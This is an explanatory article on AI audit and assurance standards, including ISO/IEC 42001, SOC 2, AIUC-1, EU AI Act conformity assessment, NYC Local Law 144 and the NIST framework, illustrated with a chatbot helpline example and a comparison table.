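# Audit standards for AI systems and their relation to assurance cases

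## What is an AI audit, and what is an assurance case?

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, against stated criteria. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the criteria and reports a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. An assurance case for acceptable safety is usually called a safety case. Auditing developed around company accounts, while assurance cases come from the engineering of safety-critical systems such as reactors and aircraft.

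Both are now used for AI because outsiders can check so little themselves. A company might say that its chatbot gives a crisis helpline number to anyone who mentions self-harm. A user can test this with a few messages, but can't see the training records, the tests that went badly or the internal versions that run without the safeguards. Some of this should stay confidential, because a full description of a safeguard would help people get past it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that publishing more will not be enough, and that independent experts need to see the private material and report on it. The paper is about "frontier" companies, whose general-purpose systems are within about a year of the best in the world, but most of its vocabulary applies to any chatbot.

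### Five words that people mix up

A company can truthfully announce that outsiders evaluated its chatbot when nobody audited anything, so the vocabulary matters more than it might seem.

Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. In everyday AI usage, the word mostly means testing the system, such as by sending the chatbot 500 messages that hint at self-harm and counting how often it gives the helpline number. Verification is narrower and means checking whether one specific claim or commitment is true, such as the company's figure for the computing power used in training. Both are forms of assessment.

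An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets the applicable standards, or both. An evaluation can be evidence in an audit, but it is not itself an audit. Suppose an evaluation found that the helpline number appeared in 485 of the 500 conversations. That result does not establish whether 97% is good enough, whether the test messages resemble what distressed people really write, or whether the tested version is the one on people's phones. An auditor has to address those questions or report that they remain open.

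"Inspection" has several meanings. Accountants use it for one procedure for gathering evidence. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for engagements on subjects other than past financial results, lists it with observation, inquiry and re-calculation. BSI, the British standards body, lists inspection as a separate function alongside testing and certification. *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), from the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, uses the word for something regulators do and adds that independent audits do not make it less important. The regulator's sense is probably the most useful one for AI, because a regulator can have legal powers that a private auditor lacks.

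Certification may follow an audit, though many audits end without a certificate. The standard definition, which the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) repeats in *What is certification?* (2021), is "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". Attestation means issuing a statement, based on a decision, that the subject has been shown to meet specified requirements. The auditor examines the subject, and the certification body makes the decision and issues the certificate, usually for a set period. The attestation statement carries no contractual or legal guarantee by itself, according to the international vocabulary for such work, as it appears in *Attestation*, a glossary page from the European cloud project Gaia-X.

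### The parties and the parts

Accountants use "audit" only for financial statements and call the wider family "assurance engagements". According to the IAASB, each engagement has at least three separate parties. The auditee is responsible for the thing being examined. The auditor examines it. The users are the people the auditor expects to act on the report. For a chatbot, they might be a regulator, an insurer or a school deciding whether to buy it. The auditee can be one of the users but not the only one. Without other users, the work is closer to consultancy, or at most a private report that the auditor restricts to the auditee.

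The IAASB lists this three-party relationship as the first of five elements. The other four are a subject, criteria, evidence and a written report whose form depends on the level of assurance. Since the parties are already covered, we can set them aside and split the report into two parts, the level of assurance and the conclusion. An audit then has five working parts: subject, criteria, evidence, level of assurance and conclusion.

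The subject of an audit has to be something an auditor can identify and measure consistently. For example, "the chatbot the company offered in its phone app from January to March" is a much better subject than "the chatbot", which is too vague.

Criteria are the benchmarks for an audit, and they can come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the auditee's own policy. Users must be able to find out what they are. The IAASB asks for criteria that are relevant, complete, neutral, understandable and reliable. Reliable criteria give reasonably consistent results when different auditors apply them in similar circumstances. Vague expectations do not qualify, so an auditor could use "the reply contains a helpline number" but not "the chatbot should be supportive". The choice of criteria also affects the result. In the IAASB's example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by counting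 complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction, while another might count repeat purchases within three months. The same customers could look happy on one measure and unhappy on the other.

AI companies write many of the benchmarks they are audited against, which weakens the audits. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company could claim only that it thought about safety before deployment. An auditor could quickly verify that claim, but the public would learn almost nothing from it. They therefore want auditors to apply outside standards and good industry practice as well as check the company's claims. NTIA likewise said that an audit should at least be able to test claims about a system's fitness for purpose, performance, processes and controls, and should apply substantive criteria whatever the company has claimed.

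Auditors need enough evidence, and it has to be good. A large amount of poor evidence may not make up for a lack of good evidence. Under the IAASB's rules of thumb, which all have exceptions, evidence from outside the auditee is more reliable than evidence from inside it, direct observation is more reliable than what someone tells the auditor, and a record made at the time is more reliable than a later recollection. Auditors also have to judge materiality, meaning how large an error must be to change their conclusion. The test is whether the error could reasonably influence the decisions of the report's users. If an AI system failed to give a helpline number in a handful of a million conversations, that might not be material, but it very well might be if those conversations were all with children.

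In an attestation engagement, usually the company measures the subject against the criteria, and the auditor checks the result. In a direct engagement, the auditor also does the measuring. For the helpline claim, the auditor would examine the company's 500 test conversations in an attestation engagement and run 500 new ones in a direct engagement.

Auditors also differ in how far they stand from the auditee, and here the numbering is a little unfortunate, since it has nothing to do with the three parties to an audit. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the international standards body, separate three cases:

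- A first-party audit is internal. The organisation conducts it or has someone conduct it on its behalf, so a consultancy that a chatbot company hires for its internal audit is still doing first-party work.
- A second-party audit comes from someone with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer. A hospital that sends its own staff to examine a chatbot supplier is an example.
- A third-party audit comes from an independent auditing organisation or a public authority.

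When people call for "AI audits", they nearly always mean audits by a third party. Brundage and colleagues' definition of frontier AI auditing requires a third party and also deep, secure access to non-public information, so it excludes an outsider who tests a chatbot only through its public website.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

No auditor can check everything, so the report has to convey how much confidence the work supports. The IAASB frames this in terms of the risk that the auditor gives a clean conclusion about something that is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce that risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk, but the work must still raise users' confidence by a meaningful amount.

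The wording of the conclusion shows which level of assurance the auditor is giving. A reasonable-assurance conclusion is a positive opinion: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." A limited-assurance conclusion is worded negatively, stating that on the work performed, "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the company broke the law. Although the two sound similar to a casual reader, an auditor giving limited assurance states only that no failure turned up, and how reassuring that is depends on how hard the auditor looked. The IAASB lets limited assurance range from barely more than inconsequential to just short of reasonable, so the label means little without the description of the work.

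Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, and an error that is material at one level is material at the other. An auditor who set out to give reasonable assurance and could not get the evidence may not relabel the job as limited. The auditor can instead give a qualified conclusion (compliance "except for" some matter), decline to give any conclusion, or withdraw. If the evidence shows a serious and widespread failure, the conclusion is adverse. The level of assurance is separate from the verdict. As Brundage and colleagues note, an auditor could in principle be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. They propose a four-step scale for AI, with limited assurance as the bottom step.

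Even reasonable assurance is less than certainty, because auditors work from samples, use judgement, and rely on evidence that is mostly persuasive rather than conclusive. Brundage and colleagues use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the more modest job that auditors have. Auditors ordinarily draw conclusions about a process only for the period they examined, and they offer no view on whether it will keep working. This widens the gap for AI, because a company can change its chatbot the following week.

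### The assurance case

An audit report gives an outsider's conclusion, whereas an assurance case sets out the reasoning for believing something about a system, usually in the words of the people who built it. An assurance case consists of a claim that could be true or false, evidence, and an argument that connects them. For example, the claim might be that a chatbot reliably directs adults in Britain who mention self-harm to a helpline. The argument might be that a separate program checks every message and adds the helpline number when it detects the topic. The evidence might be that the program missed 12 cases in tests on 10,000 realistic conversations. These figures are invented, but they show how the format lets a critic question each part, such as whether the conversations were realistic or whether the program sees every message. Real cases break the main claim into many smaller ones,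 and engineers often draw them as diagrams in a standard notation. Auditors can examine a company's safety cases too, and Brundage and colleagues expect them to do so directly at all but the lowest level of their scale.

### Why "audit" covers two different jobs

*Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), distinguishes compliance assurance from risk assurance. Compliance assurance measures a system against standards set in advance, while risk assurance starts from open questions about how the system behaves and what harm it might do. Certification and business audits are forms of compliance assurance, while impact assessments, bias audits and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) are forms of risk assurance.

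The CDEI's examples suggest that compliance audits and bias audits share a name because two practices with different methods were both applied to AI. The compliance audit descends from the checking of financial statements, which spread to tax and data protection. The bias audit descends from experiments on discrimination, in which sociologists submitted two equally good CVs, one under a white British-sounding name and one under a South Asian-sounding name, and observed the responses. The frequent lack of an agreed standard to compare an AI system with probably added to the confusion. Without a standard to apply, an auditor ends up asking open questions, whatever the work is called. The CDEI called this lack of standards the main barrier to compliance assurance in 2021, and three years later NTIA was still describing audits that went ahead while the technical standards were being developed.

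The CDEI treats independent third parties as essential for compliance assurance but optional for risk assurance, so a reader can't tell from the word "audited" whether anyone independent was involved. ISO's definition of an audit requires criteria and a judgement of how far the evidence meets them. A purely exploratory study is therefore not an audit, though it may be more valuable than one. Criteria cover only the failures that somebody anticipated, and a chatbot could meet every requirement of a standard and still harm people in a way the standard doesn't address. The boundary between the two kinds of assurance can also move, since the CV experiment would become a compliance check if a regulator set a method and a threshold for it. The CDEI thought the two should work together, with companies looking for problems in their own systems and outsiders then testing how well they had done this.

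### Model, product and company

"The chatbot" can refer to at least three things that an auditor might examine. The model is the trained network that produces the text. The product is the model plus everything the company puts around it: the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), filters that block certain incoming or outgoing messages, search and other tools, and memory of earlier chats. The third is the company itself, including its procedures for deciding what to release, its response to incidents and its security. Brundage and colleagues treat the model and product as one area and governance as another, and they add computing hardware because a company's use of its computers can reveal unannounced training runs or internal systems.

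A finding about one layer often does not carry over to the next. Testing the bare model with its filters off shows what it can do in the worst case, but little about what a teenager with the phone app will see. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge the whole system from one part. A company can change the chatbot's behaviour without changing the model by relaxing a filter, switching on a new tool or routing some users to a different model. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still help with them inside software that chains many steps together. Conversely, strong controls can keep a worrying model fairly safe. An auditor may also examine the well-behaved flagship product while a riskier internal version with wider permissions goes unexamined.

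For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the whole company as the most important unit. That seems right for broad claims about risk but excessive for narrow ones. An audit of the helpline claim can focus on the product if the report names the version, settings and dates. An audit of the claim that criminals cannot access the model's dangerous abilities also has to cover the company, because anyone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) can run it without the product's filters.

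## What do the existing standards for AI audits check?

No single standard governs AI audits. Accountants, quality managers, product regulators and a city council each wrote rules for what they already knew how to examine, whether a company's procedures, the controls around one service, a product about to go on sale or the results of using it. Two auditors checking the helpline claim might therefore look at different evidence, such as the safety committee's minutes or a count of replies. The EU's Digital Services Act and Illinois's SB 315 add yearly audits for very large online services and frontier AI developers, respectively.

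### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management system

The main standard for a company's procedures is *Information technology – Artificial intelligence – Management system* (2023), which practitioners call ISO/IEC 42001. It was published by ISO and the IEC, ISO's partner body for electrical standards. A management system consists of the parts of an organisation that set policies and objectives, and the processes for achieving them, so its auditor mostly examines people, documents and routines. The standard suits organisations of any size that provide or use AI. A chatbot developer and a bakery that uses the chatbot to take orders could both be certified.

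Clauses 4 to 10 contain the main requirements. The company must decide which activities its management system covers (clause 4), and its top managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities (clause 5). The company must plan for risks (clause 6), provide competent staff and controlled documents (clause 7) and carry out its plans (clause 8). It must then monitor the results, audit itself and report to management (clause 9), and correct what went wrong (clause 10). ISO's standards for quality and information security use the same clause structure, so a company can run the management systems together.

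Most of the substantive requirements are in clause 6. The company sets its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. For each risk, it assesses the possible consequences for itself, individuals and societies and, where applicable, how likely the risk realistically is. Repeating the assessment should give consistent and comparable results. The company then chooses how to treat the risks, and designated managers approve the plan and accept any remaining risk. A separate impact assessment covers how the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse affect people.

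Annex A is a checklist of controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. It has 38 controls under nine objectives, as Mohandas explains on the website of the non-profit Women in CyberSecurity, and they cover areas such as training data, suppliers and information for users. A company does not have to adopt them all. It checks its own controls against the list for omissions, adds others if it needs them, and records and justifies each inclusion and exclusion in a "statement of applicability".

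Auditors have good reason to start with this statement, because a company that wants an easy audit can exclude the awkward controls. Matt Davies, chief product officer at the compliance-software vendor SureCloud, reports in *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls* that he regularly sees companies with a strong AI policy mark half of Annex A "not applicable" without evidence.

Suppose a developer has listed the risk that its chatbot fails to direct a suicidal user to help. One control in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the developer to document how it tests its systems and what criteria it applies. The auditor can ask for the test plan, the results and the name of the manager who approved the release. If the plan set a threshold of 90% and the chatbot scored 91%, the developer followed its procedure. The auditor can question whether 90% fits the developer's risk criteria, but the developer wrote those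 too, and the standard does not set a threshold.

Leaving out fixed thresholds is reasonable, because a threshold that suits a mental-health chatbot would make little sense for one that recommends films, and a standard full of numbers would go out of date with every new model. But it also means that two companies with very different tolerances for harm can both conform. The statement of applicability differs from an assurance case because it explains why each control is included or excluded, but the company never has to argue that the controls together make the chatbot safe enough. The company would have to make that argument under a safety-case standard such as UL 4600 or in an assurance case built to ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026.

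### How a company gets the certificate and keeps it

ISO writes standards, and separate bodies certify companies against them, following the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. In stage 1 of the audit, the auditors read the documents, check the scope and decide whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff, watch the work and sample records to find out whether people do what the documents describe.

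A failure to meet a requirement is a nonconformity. It is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. For example, if company rules require a safety review before each release and auditors find that one of ten sampled releases had no review, they would probably record a minor nonconformity. If six had no review, that would suggest that the company mostly doesn't follow the procedure, which is a major nonconformity. The company must correct a major nonconformity, and the certification body must verify the correction, before it can issue a certificate. For a minor one, the company only needs an acceptable plan to correct it.

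People who did not take part in the audit make the final decision on certification. The certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system, and carry out a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. If a company released a new model a week after a surveillance audit, almost a year might pass before the auditors looked at how it handled the release. The certificate would stay valid in the meantime, whatever the new model is like, because it covers the company's procedures for managing such changes.

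National accreditation bodies assess the certification bodies, some of which hold several accreditations. BSI, for example, is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by bodies in the United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general ones for certification bodies. They cover what audit teams need to know about AI and how certification bodies should calculate the length of an audit. Length matters because a certification body that competes on price has a reason to send fewer people for fewer days.

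ISO 19011, the source of the distinction between first-, second- and third-party audits, gives guidance on planning an audit, choosing samples, interviewing staff and turning evidence into findings. Auditors should accept as evidence only information they can verify to some degree, so when a manager says "we always test the crisis filter", the auditor has reason to ask for the test log. Because ISO 19011 is guidance, companies cannot be certified to it. It also contains little on testing a language model, because it is meant for management systems of every kind, including those of food factories.

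### Which chatbot companies hold certificates?

Several large providers obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 existed. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 that covered Amazon Bedrock (a service for using AI models), Amazon Q Business (a workplace assistant), and two tools that extract text from documents and speech. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that the assessment firm Schellman had certified its AI management system. Microsoft's certificate, from later that year, covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, the assistants it sells with its office software.

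These scopes are easy to misread. One Amazon certificate covered a chatbot and a document scanner but not Alexa, the company's best-known conversational product, so "Amazon is certified" would be a poor summary. Even for a product within the scope, the certificate applies to the management system around the product. The public usually sees a short document with the company's name, the standard, the scope and the dates. The company normally keeps the audit report, which would show the nonconformities and what the auditors sampled.

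### Controls at a service company: ISAE 3000 and SOC 2

Accountants assess the same companies by checking individual controls. They can work under the IAASB's ISAE 3000, which contains no criteria for AI, so the company and its auditor must find suitable criteria elsewhere or write them. The large accounting firms already sell this work. PwC UK (2025) announced a service called "Assurance for AI", which offers formal independent assurance over a client's AI controls, and distinguished it from the firm's advisory work.

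The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, publishes the SOC 2 criteria, which licensed accountants use to examine a company's information systems. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists the subjects as security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is compulsory, and the company chooses which of the others to include. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

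For the helpline chatbot, one control might be that engineers test every change to the crisis filter before releasing it. A Type 2 auditor could take a list of the year's 200 changes, pick 25 and look for a test record dated before each release. If one record is missing, the report lists an exception, and the auditor judges whether it is serious enough to affect the opinion. The report is more informative than a certificate because it shows each control, the auditor's test of it and the outcome. However, SOC 2 reports are not for the general public, and customers typically read them under a confidentiality agreement.

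The auditor in this example learns that engineers tested 24 of the 25 changes, but not whether the tests accurately predict how the chatbot treats a distressed person. The company also writes its own system description and the commitments that the auditor judges the controls against. A chatbot that never gives out the helpline number could still have a SOC 2 report with no exceptions if the company made no commitment to provide the number.

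The AICPA is now proposing to add AI to the criteria. Umesh reports that a draft published in October 2026 adds "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data), disclosure of AI-generated outputs, training-data management and automated decisions. Comments close on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the new criteria, they will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, and companies may adopt them early. The additions may have a limited effect, because under the current criteria a point of focus only illustrates what a good control might address, and a company can meet a criterion without satisfying every point.

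SOC 2 also has a quality problem. The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, has reported warnings from accountants that a push for high-volume, "fast and easy" SOC services may reduce quality and objectivity. A SOC 2 report on an AI company can only be as good as the auditor's sampling, which customers have little means of judging.

### AIUC-1 and the testing of AI agents

In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the offering combines a SOC 2 examination with certification under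 AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard, and includes technical retesting every quarter. Desai's firm sells this kind of assessment. The offering is still in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

AIUC-1, a standard from 2025, has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Fin sells a customer-service chatbot certified under the standard, and its *AIUC-1 Certification* divides the process into scoping, evidence collection, technical testing and a final audit report. When Schellman became an auditor for the scheme, it said that an accredited auditor gathers the evidence on controls, while AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate. Sensiba, another auditing firm, reports that auditors must review production code, configuration and logs, and that testing must include thousands of adversarial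 prompts. The certificate lasts twelve months.

Of the standards so far, this one comes closest to checking the chatbot's behaviour. One of its mandatory controls, which myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* reproduces, requires companies to "appoint expert third-parties to evaluate hallucinated outputs at least every 3 months". (Hallucinated outputs are false statements that a model presents as fact.) The requirement specifies the type of tester and the frequency but sets no maximum error rate, so a buyer would still want to see the results.

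Besides Fin, certificate holders include the legal-AI company Harvey and the coding tools Cursor and Lovable, according to KPMG. As with ISO/IEC 42001, the scope of each certificate needs checking. CFO Dive reported that KPMG's own certificate covers one agent, aIQ Capture, which interviews the accounting firm's staff by voice to collect their expertise. It does not cover the AI that KPMG uses on client work in general. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that the certification is evidence of rigour but does not eliminate risk.

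In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser criticizes the standard for not defining "AI agent", which lets the vendor decide what counts as one and which agent, tools and data flows to submit. He adds that documents alone can satisfy some controls in the safety and society areas. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to also ask for the latest quarterly retest.

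His biggest concern is that AIUC has too many roles. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. By contrast, ISO/IEC 42001 relies on separately accredited certification bodies. AIUC's founders answer that selling insurance gives them a reason to be honest, because they would lose money if certified agents caused damage. This argument has some force for losses that the policies cover, such as a customer-service agent paying out false refunds, but it is much weaker for harms that rarely lead to insurance claims, such as a chatbot handling a distressed teenager badly, which may cost the insurer nothing.

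### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act takes its approach from product safety. Before a provider puts a "high-risk" AI system on the European market, it must show that the system meets the Act's requirements for risk management, training data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This process is called conformity assessment, and in many cases the provider carries it out alone.

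For most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider assesses itself. It verifies its own quality-management system, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and checks that the design process and the post-sale monitoring plan match the documentation. This "internal control" is a first-party assessment and has the same weaknesses as any other.

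The rules can be stricter for biometric systems, such as those for remote facial recognition. Their providers may choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied the official European standards. Otherwise, they need a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated. The notified body examines the quality-management system and the technical documentation. It can see the training data, and it can demand more tests or run its own. It may get access to the trained model, but only if other ways of verifying conformity have proved insufficient. When AI is part of a product that already needs outside approval, such as many medical devices, the product's assessor also checks the AI requirements.

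At the end of the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. If a notified body did the checking, it also issues a certificate, and its identification number appears beside the mark. The mark otherwise looks the same as when the provider did the checking itself. A substantial modification to the system requires a new assessment.

A general-purpose chatbot is not automatically high-risk, because the category depends on the intended use. A company that sells the same chatbot for ranking job applicants would need a conformity assessment for that product. A conformity assessment would probably never cover the helpline feature in an ordinary consumer chatbot.

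The Act's requirements are broad. It calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for instance, and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but only once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but the first to reach public consultation, a draft on quality management called prEN 18286, did so only in October 2025. CEN and CENELEC then adopted emergency measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

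Lawmakers have responded by postponing the duties for high-risk systems through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A provider that assesses itself before the harmonised standards are available has to interpret words like "appropriate" alone, so outsiders learn less from a declaration made in that period than its format suggests.

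An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not fill this gap. The standard now has a 2026 European edition, with the prefix "EN", but adoption as a European standard does not by itself create the presumption. Companies also use ISO/IEC 42001 to manage risks in pursuit of their own objectives, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever the company's objectives are. Because of this difference in purpose, CEN and CENELEC drafted a separate quality-management standard.

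### New York's bias audits measure outcomes

New York City's Local Law 144 is unusual in requiring auditors to calculate a result. It covers tools that substantially help or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion, which could include a chatbot that interviews and scores applicants. Since July 2023, employers have been allowed to use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the world's first to require companies to conduct and publish algorithmic bias audits of commercial products.

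The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The calculation covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. Here is an invented example with 700 applicants:

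| Group | Applicants | Moved forward | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 300 | 150 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.40 |

If we compare only men with women, 200 of 400 men moved forward (50%) and 120 of 300 women did (40%), so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. The ratio for Black applicants as a whole is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. Neither ratio shows that the entire gap comes from Black women, whose ratio is 0.40, so the combined categories are one of the better features of the city's rules.

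Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer in New York could publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it would risk a lawsuit under others. American employment lawyers often use a "four-fifths" rule of thumb from federal guidelines of 1978, under which a ratio below 0.80 is evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 specifies exactly how to calculate the ratio but not which results are acceptable, which is nearly the reverse of ISO/IEC 42001.

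The ratio also covers only one kind of problem. *Null Compliance* avoids the term "bias audit" because the law requires auditors to measure only differences in selection between groups defined by race and gender. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives two examples of hiring software problems that show the ratio's limits. In one, a tutoring company settled a case with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had accused it of using software that rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An audit by sex and race could easily miss that because age is not one of its categories. In the other, a reporter answered an AI interview entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English. If the tool was equally inaccurate for every group, its impact ratios would not reveal the problem.

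The data can be a further weakness. An employer can sometimes rely on an audit that pooled records from many employers using the same tool, or on test data when there are too few real records. The published ratio may then be weak evidence about that employer's own applicants.

Early compliance looked poor. *Null Compliance* reports that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 bias audits and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the definition. The law leaves that decision largely to employers, and outsiders can't see it, so when an audit is missing, the public can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

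In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how well the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144. The report called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's reviewers had found one instance of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17 potential instances among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide. The 17 are only potential instances, so they don't establish a violation rate, but the two official reviews still differed widely.

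*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) adds that the Comptroller found inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records, little proactive enforcement and inadequate review of the bias audits. The department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Even when the requirement is as concrete as a published ratio, someone has to check that the number exists and that the auditor calculated it properly.

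### Why the NIST framework has no pass mark

Many audit proposals refer to the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. NTIA describes it as a recommended set of approaches to managing AI risk. The framework has four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "Map" covers the context and possible harms, "Measure" covers testing and tracking, and "Manage" covers the organisation's response to the risks. NIST divides each function into outcomes, such as regular evaluation of a system for safety risks. A companion document from 2024 applies the framework to generative AI and suggests more than 200 actions.

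These outcomes can guide an auditor's questions. If a company claims to follow the framework, the auditor can ask which harms it mapped for the helpline chatbot, how it measured them and who decided what to do about them. However, the framework is voluntary, and NIST deliberately leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance. One safety outcome is that the remaining risk stays within that tolerance. Unless the company has written its tolerance down, two auditors could agree on every fact about a chatbot and still disagree on whether it meets that outcome.

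The framework therefore does not meet the IAASB's requirements for criteria, particularly on reliability. Zeltser also notes that it has no direct route to certification. A company can still make it auditable by choosing the outcomes that apply, setting a measure and a threshold for each, and publishing these criteria. For example, "The chatbot is evaluated regularly for safety risks" might become "each release gives a correct helpline number in at least 99% of 2,000 test conversations". An auditor could check the second version, but it would be the company's own criterion, and a statement that the company "complies with NIST" would not show that the company had chosen the 99% threshold.

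### Standards for the tests themselves

Almost all of these standards eventually depend on somebody testing the AI system, but they give little detail on how to do it. Two competent testers could report different figures for how often the same chatbot gives a helpline number, because one used blunt messages and the other used hints, or because one counted an outdated phone number as a success. ISO, IEC and NIST are working on this problem.

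ISO and IEC are developing a series on testing AI, numbered 42119. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a technical specification from 2025, gives an overview and shows how established software testing methods apply to AI systems. Further parts cover red teaming and the quality of generative systems that respond to text prompts, which would include chatbots. Chatbots are hard to test with conventional methods because those compare an output with a known correct answer, whereas a chatbot can give many acceptable replies to the same message and may reply differently the next time. A test standard for chatbots therefore has to address how to sample conversations, how often to repeat them and how to grade the answers.

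NIST has tried to speed up standard-setting with "zero drafts", early texts that it prepares with public comment and then offers to standards bodies. In July 2025 it published an outline for one on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, which covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. This work could make test results easier to compare and repeat, but regulators, customers or the companies themselves will still decide how many failures are acceptable.

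Where auditors cannot yet rely on agreed standards, NTIA recommends that they disclose their methodological choices so that others can evaluate their work. This seems a reasonable minimum, because a helpline rate means little without at least a description of the test messages.

### The standards side by side

| Standard or law | Object | Criteria | Method | Form of result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
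| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's AI management system | Clauses 4–10 and the controls the company selects | Document review, interviews and sampled records | Certificate, usually for three years | The company sets its own acceptable risk, and the chatbot's behaviour may go untested |
| ISAE 3000 | Any suitable subject, including AI controls | None supplied for AI | Depends on the subject and the level of assurance | Report with a limited or reasonable assurance conclusion | Quality depends on criteria from elsewhere |
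| SOC 2 | Controls over a service's information systems | AICPA criteria and the company's own commitments | Tests of control design and, in Type 2, operation | Auditor's report, usually confidential | Working controls do not establish good replies |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent that the vendor selects | More than 50 controls in six areas | Evidence review and adversarial tests, with quarterly retests | Twelve-month certificate | Vendor-defined scope, and one company with several roles |
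| EU AI Act conformity assessment | A high-risk AI system and its provider's quality management | Requirements of the Act, with detail from harmonised standards | Self-assessment or a notified body | Declaration and CE mark, sometimes a certificate | Often no outsider, and most general chatbots fall outside it |
| Local Law 144 | Results of a hiring or promotion tool | A required calculation without a pass mark | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Published summary with impact ratios | Omits age, disability and whether the tool works |
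| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | An organisation's handling of AI risk | Voluntary outcomes without thresholds | Self-directed, and an auditor may use it as a guide | No official certificate | Someone must first turn the outcomes into criteria |

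## What must the EU's yearly audit of ChatGPT establish?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. One of these duties is a yearly independent audit. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". According to *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to come under these duties.

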